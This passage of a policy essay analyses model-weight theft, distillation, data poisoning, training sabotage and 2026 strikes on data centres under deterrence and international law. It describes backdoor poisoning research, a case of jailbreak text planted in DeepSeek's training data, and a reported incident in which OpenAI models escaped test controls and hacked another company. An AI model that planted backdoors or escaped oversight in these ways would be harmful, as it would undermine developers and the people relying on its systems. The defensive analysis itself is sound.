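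Governments can treat pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system for a possible later attack, as too minor or too serious. An intruder in a water plant has little reason to leave if the government treats the access as ordinary spying. But the intruder is also unlikely to believe a threat to treat the intrusion as an act of war, because the water supply has not been disrupted.

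A government can avoid part of the problem by attaching its threats to acts instead of labels, for example by announcing that it will sanction anyone who damages a power grid, whatever lawyers call the damage. Deterrence needs clarity about what is forbidden, and Nye notes that optimists valued Xi's 2015 promise because it gave the United States a standard to hold China to. But he also sees a difficulty, since an opponent who knows exactly where each punishment begins can operate just below that point. A government might therefore be precise about the forbidden act and vague about the penalty, although an attacker who has seen it bluff before may assume there is no penalty.

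## Whether stealing model weights is only espionage

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an AI developer's network in peacetime, copies the weights of its best model, and leaves. By the usual test this is espionage, because the developer's machines work as they did before and nobody gets hurt. A promise to punish anyone who damages a power grid would therefore not deter the theft.

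Governments have treated the theft of bigger secrets as espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly sooner than it had expected and executed two other Soviet spies, but it never treated the theft as an attack. So a secret's importance alone does not make stealing it more than espionage.

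Under American criminal law, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is "economic espionage". In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of this crime for copying files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. American officials would also find it awkward to call the theft of model weights something graver, since Michael Hayden's defence of the OPM theft would apply equally to American spies who stole a leading Chinese model.

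### What the owner loses

Kurosaki argues that model weights are themselves a capability, so "a state that loses the asset loses the capability". The personnel files that hackers took from OPM, by contrast, held information about American capability.

Taken literally, that is wrong. The owner still has its copy and can go on running it, selling access to it and improving it. What it has lost is exclusivity, meaning that it is no longer the only one who can run the model or decide what the model may do. The size of that loss is

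$$V_{\text{alone}} - V_{\text{shared}},$$

where the first term is what the model is worth to its owner while nobody else has it, and the second is what it is worth once the thief has it too. For a company that sells help with office work, the two may be nearly equal. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state such as Russia could not make money by offering a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. For an army that counts on being the only one with a certain ability, the second term may be far lower. Kurosaki's claim is about right for military advantage, then, and much too strong for most other uses.

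His argument is stronger on what the thief gains. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, and Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas weights are the finished product. The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but someone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The owner cannot disable a stolen model the way it can make a stolen password useless by changing it.

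Still, serving a large model to many users takes many chips. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that gives the United States 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. China's share is plenty for its hackers to run a stolen model, but probably not enough for Chinese companies to use it as widely as American ones could. The thief's advantage also ends once developers in his own country catch up or anyone publishes an equally good model, which may take only months.

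Stealing a model's weights can also make the owner's copy less dependable, a loss that Kurosaki does not mention and the one that brings the theft closest to sabotage. The thief can study his own copy at leisure to find inputs that make it ignore its instructions or misread what it sees, then try them on the owner's copy. If the owner's armed forces rely on the model, they can depend on it less, even though the thief changed nothing on their machines. The thief may also use the model for hacking. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that Chinese AI able to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos at hacking would make intrusions by groups like Volt Typhoon faster and harder to detect. That warning is about imitations of Mythos, but a stolen copy would match it exactly.

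None of this damage happens during the theft. The stolen weights are more like the passwords that Volt Typhoon collected, which someone may or may not use later. Calling the copying itself sabotage because of what could follow would be a mistake. But a government that calls the theft "only espionage" is judging it by the condition of the developer's servers, which show no damage.

The developer also could not tell whether the espionage was commercial or political, because the thief's government can give the same weights to its companies and to its own hackers.

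### What the law lets the victim do

None of the three camps would call remote copying a use of force, so none would allow a military response. They disagree about whether it is unlawful at all.

| Camp | Is copying weights over a network a breach? | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (African Union, probably France) | Yes | Retorsion; for France, countermeasures too |
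| Only harmful effects count (Tallinn Manual 2.0, Japan) | Usually not, because the system keeps working | Retorsion |
| Sovereignty is not accepted, or not clearly accepted, as a separate rule (Britain, United States) | Not for Britain; unclear for the United States | Retorsion, unless it can point to some other breach |

Among states in the strict camp, France could respond by hacking the thief, for instance to delete the stolen weights, if it met the conditions for countermeasures. The African Union has left open whether it would allow that.

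The second camp's view might extend to the theft of weights. Kurosaki cites another lawyer, Chircop, who proposes that a breach of sovereignty requires only harm that is more than trivial. Kurosaki reasons that a state that restricts the export of weights for security reasons has shown it does not consider their loss trivial. The Biden administration introduced such a restriction, but the United States rescinded it in May 2025. Kurosaki treats the original rule as lasting evidence of the US government's view, though a defendant could just as well cite the repeal.

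Britain's approach is the least suited to covering this kind of theft. It relies on the ban on coercive intervention, and secretly copying a file does not force a government into any decision. Kurosaki's example is a 2023 trial in which Britain, the United States and Australia connected their drones and retrained AI models in flight. If a hostile state had copied the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the theft a breach of sovereignty.

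Any country can still impose sanctions or bring criminal charges, since both rest on its own law. Kurosaki objects that allies would then be acting side by side without having agreed that the theft was illegal, and they would need that agreement for any joint response beyond retorsion.

Whether stealing model weights is legal could depend more on how the thief gets in than on what he takes. The traditional tolerance of espionage does not clearly extend to spies who enter a country without its consent. Even a government that considers remote copying lawful might therefore conclude that an intelligence officer broke international law by slipping into the country and carrying the same weights out of a data centre on a disk.

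### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and public reporting since then does not appear to contain one. Model weights have leaked, however. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied for early use. In both cases the weights came from people who had received them legitimately, and the public found out because the leakers published them, which an intelligence service would not do.

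The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and a developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to say little. Claims that weights have been stolen are also weakly supported. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) relays a judgment by the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese spying probably already reaches important secrets, including weights. The technical example it quotes is much narrower, an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small model from the power its hardware draws. A thief who had the architecture, which is the plan of the model, would still need to steal the weights or train the model himself.

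### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for judging how well weights are protected. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
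| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

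The levels describe which attackers a developer can stop, so a developer that doesn't improve its security can drop to a lower level as hacking gets cheaper. Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Developers publish too little for outsiders to place them exactly. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that it was aiming to stop sophisticated attackers other than states, which is roughly SL3. One of its measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The time a thief needs is

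$$t = \frac{S}{r},$$

where $S$ is the size of the file and $r$ the rate at which he can send it out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. At 100 million bits a second he would need about 22 hours, and at 1 million about three months, during which the developer has a fair chance of noticing. The limit does not help against someone who leaves with a disk, or against a theft from another data centre where the company keeps a copy to serve its customers.

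In August 2025 Arnold, quoting another critic, called the leading laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". CNAS wrote ten months later that American companies had invested heavily in protecting their weights. Both may be right, since a company can spend a great deal and still fall short of SL4. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped the controls on a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its internal research systems. The incident slightly favours the critics, because SL3 already includes stopping a capable insider. It does not show that a foreign spy could have reached the weights, since the models started inside the company and were not trying to steal them.

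### Distillation, or copying through the front door

Most public accusations of AI theft concern distillation, which doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. According to CNAS, it can also use the stronger model to clean its training data or to grade its own model's attempts at hard problems. Companies routinely do this legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. American officials object when Chinese developers do it on a large scale through accounts that hide who they are.

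A distiller gets only an imitation of the abilities he asked about, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the whole model. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, has said the distilled copies do not match the full abilities of the originals. Distillation is also easier to detect, because every question passes through the victim's servers.

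In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an outside estimate that this amounts to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It says each company's share would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked answers thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1 model. If the three split the total equally, each would have 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens they used.

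The timing of the traffic is stronger evidence than its volume. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they don't usually switch all together across a network of disguised accounts.

In July a White House official also accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA called Chinese tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The agencies counted six companies and dated the activity to at least late 2024 (OffSeq, 2026, *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models*).

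Much of this evidence comes from the accused companies' competitors or from a government in a technological race with China. The accusers probably have the account records to show that someone queried their models at scale, but showing how much this helped is much harder. CNAS concedes that measuring the gain would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a company's focus on useful skills would produce this pattern.

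Some Chinese specialists seem to accept part of the charge. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". But a Chinese developer could answer that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Johnson notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is a fraught question. An American company defending itself against authors in court would have trouble arguing that the question is simple.

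Whether distillation is espionage depends on what the distiller extracts. Many developers hide the step-by-step reasoning behind a model's answers, so using deceptive prompts to extract it is a way of secretly obtaining information the developer wants to keep private. Ordinary answers are different because the developer sold them. Using them to train a rival model breaks the terms of sale, and opening the account under a false name may be fraud, but neither is much like breaking into a network.

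### NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283

On 23 April 2026, in a memorandum (NSTM-4) signed by Kratsios, the White House accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, describes the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts and of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its own rules. The *Washington Examiner* called this espionage in its headline and wrote that foreigners were "cracking into" American networks, which makes distillation sound like stealing weights.

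The memorandum promised to share intelligence with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, but its only promise about punishment was to "explore a range of measures". The next day the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

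A bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, would go further. As introduced, it would require the government to investigate which foreign entities carry out "model extraction attacks", publish their names, and decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies. The president could also freeze their American property. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without opposition in April, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million up to 2031. The bill had evidently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

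U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) may not cover the theft of weights. It mentions weights among the things that attackers acquire, but it defines an attack as extracting a model's capabilities by "querying" it in forbidden ways, and a spy who copies the weights never queries the model. Prosecutors could charge the spy under older laws, but the Act's new list and sanctions were written for extraction through queries.

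Critics think the definition is too broad in another way, because it can count someone as an attacker just for breaking terms of service, which companies write themselves and change often. They also complain that the government could put a company on the public list on thin evidence supplied by its American rivals (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). They want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. This would help deterrence too, since other governments are more likely to support a penalty if they can see the reason for it. Congress has not settled what the offence is. A second bill, from October, would ask a federal standards agency to work with industry to define distillation attacks (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

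### Why locks matter more than threats

A thief holds back when the expected gain from the theft is less than the cost of the operation plus the expected punishment. For model weights, the gain from a successful theft is large and the chance of punishment is small.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weights are worth 500 to a foreign state, which has a one in five chance of getting them. The expected gain is 100. The operation costs 20, and the harshest sanctions that the victim would plausibly impose would cost the thief 200. The thief holds back only if

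$$q > \frac{100-20}{200} = 0.4.$$

The victim can punish only the thefts that it discovers and can attribute. If it solves half of them, it would have to punish more than 80 percent of those to deter the thief, and no government responds to espionage that reliably. If sanctions stay the same but better security cuts the thief's chance of success to one in 25, the expected gain drops to 20, which is no more than the operation costs, and even a slight risk of punishment is enough to deter the theft.

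Security is harder to improve in practice than in a hypothetical example. A state that values the weights highly can spend more on stealing them, and RAND's top level assumes an attacker with a budget of up to a billion dollars. The thief can also choose whom to steal from. If three companies have models of similar quality, the thief can target the one with the weakest security, so a careful company's spending may only divert the theft to a competitor. That is a good argument for common security standards, whatever one thinks of other AI regulation.

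Late discovery weakens punishment further. If a stolen model keeps its advantage for $L$ months and the victim finds out after $D$ months, then the share of the benefit that any response could still take away is at most

$$1-\frac{D}{L}.$$

If the lead is twelve months and the theft is discovered after nine, a quarter of the lead remains. Volt Typhoon spent at least five years in some networks, and a stolen model would be obsolete by then.

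Distillation should be easier to deter by threats, because it goes on for months and the victim can watch it. The accused are companies that want foreign customers, and a president can withhold sanctions as long as they behave. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the United States its leverage. The evidence so far is discouraging. The American warning in April named Moonshot. If the White House is right about Fable, which Anthropic released in June, Moonshot carried on regardless. CNAS describes a Chinese reseller of access to American models that lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses. But the United States had threatened little, so this tests warnings more than sanctions.

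### What a victim could still threaten afterwards

Once a thief has the weights, a threat can no longer deter that theft. It might still deter the thief from using them, or deter others who are watching from attempting a similar theft.

Sanctions would have to target someone who wants to trade. An intelligence service does not care about being on the Entity List, but a company that builds products on stolen weights might. CNAS proposes sanctioning the middlemen who sell access first, then the Chinese developers if they do not stop. That plan suits distillation better than theft. If a developer stops querying American models, the companies that run them will see the traffic fall. Theft leaves much less to bargain over, because nobody can check that a thief who promises to delete the weights has deleted every copy.

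Chip controls are more useful, because a stolen model is of little use without chips to run it. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff). In December three bills to further restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines came close to passing as part of the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

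These controls reduce $G$, so they are a form of denial. They would do little as a punishment, since China expects them whether or not it steals. To use chips as a threat, a government would have to keep allowing some sales and be willing to stop them after a theft. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urges Washington to link its response to distillation with access to chips, and the same reasoning applies to weights. However, a state that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model has more reason to steal one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Tighter controls may therefore lower the value of a stolen model while making theft more attractive relative to training one.

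The victim's last option is to hack into the thief's data centre and wipe the stolen weights or damage the machines that run them. To succeed, its hackers would have to find every copy, and a careful thief will keep one offline. Damage to the chips would take longer to undo, but the victim would have answered espionage with sabotage, and the thief's government could present itself as the injured party. A victim that takes the strict view of sovereignty could call the attack a countermeasure, but one that thinks remote copying is lawful has no breach to answer and would need another legal basis.

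The victim could also prepare the sabotage in advance by leaving a decoy model with a hidden fault where a thief would find it, as in Thomas Reed's story of the doctored Soviet pipeline software. If this worked, no one would have to break into the thief's network. Even a rumour of decoys would force thieves to test whatever they took. But a faulty model that ended up running a hospital or a power station could hurt people who had no part in the theft, and its makers would find it hard to argue that they had only been guarding a secret.

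## Attacks on AI training, from hidden tampering to destroyed data centres

An attacker can plant a hidden fault in a model during training, and the owner may then use the model without suspecting anything. A state that wanted faster results could shut down the training site with a cyberattack, which the owner would notice within minutes. It could also bomb the site, as Iran, Russia and Ukraine bombed data centres in 2026. For deterrence, how soon the victim knows it was attacked matters at least as much as what the attack damages.

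### How little poisoned data it takes

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. An outsider who wants to poison that data therefore starts by placing bad material where developers will collect it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten large collections of images. Such a collection is a list of web addresses from which developers later download the pictures. Some of the addresses lapse before then, and whoever buys them can substitute different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two collections, or about 40,000 pictures in the smaller one. They also showed that someone could insert a false passage into the copies of Wikipedia that developers use, even if volunteers deleted it from the site minutes later.

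The $60 buys only the chance to supply bad data to a developer. Experiments with image models had suggested that poisoning 0.01 percent of the data could be enough to cause some targeted mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a collection of this size. Six of the ten collections now let developers check that a picture has not changed. Leading developers also assemble their own data, and nobody has published what it would cost to poison that data.

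*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the models to write normally until they saw the phrase and then produce gibberish.

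A hundred poisoned documents failed. With 250, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned share of the training text is

$$\frac{n\ell}{20N},$$

where $n$ is the number of poisoned documents, $\ell$ their average length in tokens, and $N$ the number of weights, since each of the main models trained on about 20 tokens per weight. With 250 documents of 1,680 tokens and 13 billion weights, the share is 0.00016 percent. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent, a figure that earlier researchers used, he would have had to plant about 155,000 documents.

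If the number stays constant, training larger models on more data does not make poisoning harder. But this is an extrapolation, because the leading models are much larger than any in the experiment. Writing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more examples. When the researchers taught another model to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

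The poison also has to get past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much planted web content survives them, and warns that undoing the damage may mean retraining the model from scratch. *AI Integrity* describes poisoning from outside as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control what gets through, but it recounts one success from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

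An insider is more likely to succeed, because he can see how the filters work and reach the private data that developers use late in training. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the poisoning attack worked.

### Damage that looks like bad luck

Training runs often break down without anyone attacking them. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. It blamed most of them on faulty hardware.

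If such failures are independent, the total over a similar period will vary by about $\sqrt{419} \approx 20$ by chance. A saboteur could therefore cause 20 extra crashes and the total would still look normal. But because developers keep saved copies, each crash might waste only half an hour, so 20 crashes would waste ten hours in 54 days, which is less than 1 percent. Stuxnet's makers faced the same limit, since they had to break centrifuges slowly to hide the damage among ordinary breakdowns.

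A fault that lets the training run continue could do more harm than one that stops it. Someone might alter chips before delivery so that they occasionally make arithmetic errors, or change the training code so that the model learns less from its data. Engineers would see only that the model was somewhat worse than they had hoped, which also happens when a research idea fails. *AI Integrity* describes tampering with the training software as quite plausible if the United States and China enter an intense AI race.

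Cruder methods are easier to catch. If an intruder changes the weights directly, the model's error rate jumps, and engineers can see the jump in their training logs. They can also find a general loss of ability by running standard tests. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model passes those tests. Even when a test reveals a problem, the developer has to work out whether anyone caused it deliberately.

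### What to call tampering, and when the law applies

Altering chips so that a training run goes wrong is sabotage, because the system no longer does its job for its owner. Planting a backdoor in a model is closest to pre-positioning, because the model works as its owner intended until someone triggers the backdoor. The hidden access is inside the model instead of the network. If the backdoor then makes a coding assistant write flaws into its owner's software, the operation is subversion in Maschmeyer's sense, because the attacker has secretly turned the system against its owner.

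Lawyers who judge an operation by its effects have nothing to assess while a backdoor lies dormant. The first harm may come two years later, in another country, through a product that a customer built on the model. That harm would be neither immediate nor direct, and immediacy and directness are two of the Tallinn Manual's factors for identifying a use of force. If investigators never trace the fault to its source, no government can invoke the law. France comes closest to an exception to this effects-based approach, because it might treat an intrusion into its military systems as a use of force before anything fails.

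The strict view of sovereignty does not solve the problem either. It forbids unauthorised access, but someone who poisons the public web may never enter the developer's computers, because the developer's own software collects the poisoned pages. International law generally does not prohibit propaganda, and a state could say that its misleading web pages were no different. It could also point out that poisoning is not always malicious, since some artists use a program called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that AI models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things.

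The same false paragraph could therefore be lawful on a website but unlawful if an intruder put it on a developer's server. This is an odd result, because the damage to the model is identical. A government that planted the paragraph on a website so that a rival's drones would fail in battle should still be held responsible, even though the paragraph reached the model indirectly. But the victim would have to prove that the government planned this, and false statements on a web page are weak evidence of a plan.

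### Why threats do little against hidden tampering

The attacker's estimate of the chance of punishment, $q$, can be split into three parts:

$$q = q_{\text{notice}} \times q_{\text{trace}} \times q_{\text{punish}}.$$

To punish an attack, the victim has to notice it, trace it to the right state and then decide to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim notices one poisoning in five, traces half of those and punishes half of the ones it traces. Then $q$ is 0.05, and a punishment that would inflict a loss of 200 adds only 10 to the attacker's expected loss. If the victim were certain to notice and nothing else changed, the same punishment would add 50.

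Better testing of models would therefore make poisoning less likely to succeed and punishment more likely. Developers can also record where their data came from, use digital fingerprints to check that nobody has altered the data or the weights, and keep clean copies of the model from earlier in training. These precautions cost money even when nobody attacks, but far less than retraining a large model.

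Sabotage that nobody recognises also sends no signal. A state might sabotage a rival's training run as a warning, but if the rival blames a bad batch of chips, it will replace them and try again. Other states will not learn that such runs risk being sabotaged.

Developers and governments could also mistake an accident for sabotage. A developer that has just lost an expensive training run may prefer to blame foreign saboteurs rather than its own mistakes, and its government may believe it. Investigators looking through hundreds of accidental failures will probably find a few that seem suspicious.

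### A training site shut for three months

Open cyberattacks on data centres have already happened in wartime. In April 2024, according to War on the Rocks, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service attacked OwenCloud, a Russian data centre, and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. Oil, aerospace and telecommunications companies and part of the Russian military depended on the data centre. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo points out that attackers can target a data centre's power and cooling systems instead of breaking into its servers, because those systems usually have weaker protection.

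In a hypothetical peacetime attack, hackers in a foreign army enter the control network of a large AI training site. They turn off the cooling, then erase the control software and the stored training code. Safety switches cut the power before anything overheats, so no machine breaks and nobody gets hurt, but the engineers need three months to rebuild and test the software before they switch the site back on. The site cost $10 billion and had a useful life of four years, so the owner has lost a sixteenth of that life, worth about $625 million. Most of the developer's customers are ordinary businesses, though it also has a contract with the defence ministry. The government traces the attack to the army unit, and the foreign government stays silent.

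| Tallinn factor | The training site | Does it favour calling the attack force? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No injury or breakage, but a very costly shutdown | Disputed |
| Immediacy | The site stopped within minutes; the delay to the next model shows months later | Mostly |
| Directness | The code caused the shutdown directly, but lost sales or military strength depend on much else | Partly |
| Invasiveness | The hackers reached the controls of a protected site | Yes |
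| Measurability | The owner can count lost days, but can only guess what the unfinished model was worth | Partly |
| Military character | Soldiers did it, to a mainly civilian site with one defence contract | Partly |
| State involvement | A state's own armed forces carried it out | Yes |
| Presumptive legality | The law has no general tolerance for disabling another country's industry | Yes |

Severity again matters most, but it is hard to judge. The training site was closed 45 times as long as the power station, which was shut down for two days. But the power station's failure left 300,000 homes without electricity, whereas nobody outside the company was relying on a model that didn't exist yet.

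A government might call the loss of a training site severe because data centres are critical infrastructure, but that is a weak reason unless the same buildings also provide services that people need now. Germany classifies data centres as critical infrastructure because, as DW explains, power supply, health care, finance and transport depend on them. That dependence is a good reason to protect a data centre that runs hospital records, for example.

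### Where lawyers would split

A lawyer applying Harold Koh's test of death, injury or significant destruction would probably say that the attackers did not use force. If the safety switches had failed and thousands of chips had burned, the same lawyer would probably say that they did, even though the attackers would have typed the same commands. Under an effects-based rule, the classification depends partly on luck, though a lawyer could reduce this by considering what damage the attackers intended or expected.

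A British lawyer would compare the shutdown with a physical attack. The comparison is easier here than with the power station, because a bomb that hit only the cooling plant could also have closed the site for three months. France and the Netherlands do not insist on physical damage, so their lawyers could call the attack a use of force if they thought the consequences serious enough. The African Union's test is whether an operation causes physical damage or "permanently disables" infrastructure, and a three-month shutdown is not permanent.

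Hardly anyone would call it an armed attack. France's example of sufficient economic damage is a failure that paralyses large parts of the country's activity, and losing $625 million would not do that to a large economy. The developer might say that the lost model would have been worth far more, or would have decided the next war. That could be true, but the legal assessment of the harm would then depend on a company's forecast about its own product.

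The disagreement about force matters less in practice, because most victims could take countermeasures without proving that anyone had used force. Governments that take either the strict or the effects-based view of sovereignty would agree that the hackers had broken the law, since the site stopped working. As with the power station, Britain would still need to show force or coercion, the American position is unclear, and any claim to self-defence would come after the attack was over.

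"Sabotage" is the best label, and it also suits deterrence. The victim knows at once that something has happened, and it can threaten sanctions without pretending that it would go to war. The threat still depends on attribution. If a government took a year to identify the army unit, the punishment would come long after the attack had served its purpose.

Preparation can shorten the delay an attacker wants to cause. A developer that keeps offline copies of its code and control software, and practises restoring them, might reopen in two weeks instead of three months, so the attacker would get about a sixth of the delay for the same effort. Developers can't prepare for burned chips in the same way, because no company can afford to keep a second set idle.

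### The strikes of 2026

States had bombed data centres before 2026. Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity. In 2026 the number of attacks rose and large commercial sites became targets. CEOBS cites NBC News for a conservative estimate of 27 attacks as of 17 October, and more followed.

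On 1 March, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran used drones to attack Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, hitting two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, but accounts differ on whether Iran aimed at it. To Vima's *Γιατί το Ιράν στοχοποιεί τα data centers των χωρών του Κόλπου;* (2026) describes it as a target, whereas Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) attributes the damage to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

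The drones started fires and cut the power, and the sprinklers then soaked the equipment. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, judged the damage moderate but the disruption extensive, with banks among those affected. The long-term consequences were worse than that early assessment suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in September Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by using copies elsewhere, but those who had kept everything in one place had not. Some of them may have had little choice, since some governments require data to stay in the country, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*.

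The strikes went in both directions. On 11 March, according to CSIS, one hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah.

A month after the Amazon strikes, Iran warned a list of American companies that it considered their sites in the Gulf targets. It then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre planned for OpenAI and first conceived as a ten-square-mile campus. Clancy and Naugle, writing around the middle of the year, noted that Iran had not carried out the threat, but by September the Emirates were reportedly reviewing the project. If Iranian strikes and threats were the reason, Iran had affected a major AI project without attacking it. In October Iran's security chief said that data centres would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

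Some of Iran's claims are disputed or unconfirmed. Iran said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the Dubai authorities denied it. It later claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but Segye Ilbo found no confirmation.

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine began on 23 September, when a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv. Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* reports that the attack disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Russia's defence ministry said the sites it was attacking handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club's summary of a TIME article. A Scientific American article on protecting data centres reports that the Ukrainian company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre that day, but only about one customer in 20 was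 affected because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones struck five data centres. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, one belonged to the social media company VK, and the state-controlled Sberbank was still building the other. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers that the company used for AI, built with American Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions. These are the clearest cases so far of a state physically attacking machines that train AI models, although nobody outside Yandex seems to know how many of the chips survived. The Council on Foreign Relations expects little effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already years behind.

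A Russian pro-war blogger told his readers that data centres had been an informal red line until President Putin crossed it. This is only partly convincing, given the missiles of 2022 and the attack on OwenCloud. But if both sides did hold back from large commercial sites, fear of retaliation did not stop Russia from ending that restraint, even though it had more to lose from an exchange of attacks. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centres are in or near Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. A senior official told reporters that Ukraine wanted to show that two could play this game, which suggests that it hoped to restore some restraint by hitting back.

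### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once states are at war, the law of armed conflict governs what they may attack. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, says a data centre can be treated as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage". He thinks there could be grounds for treating it as one if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools.

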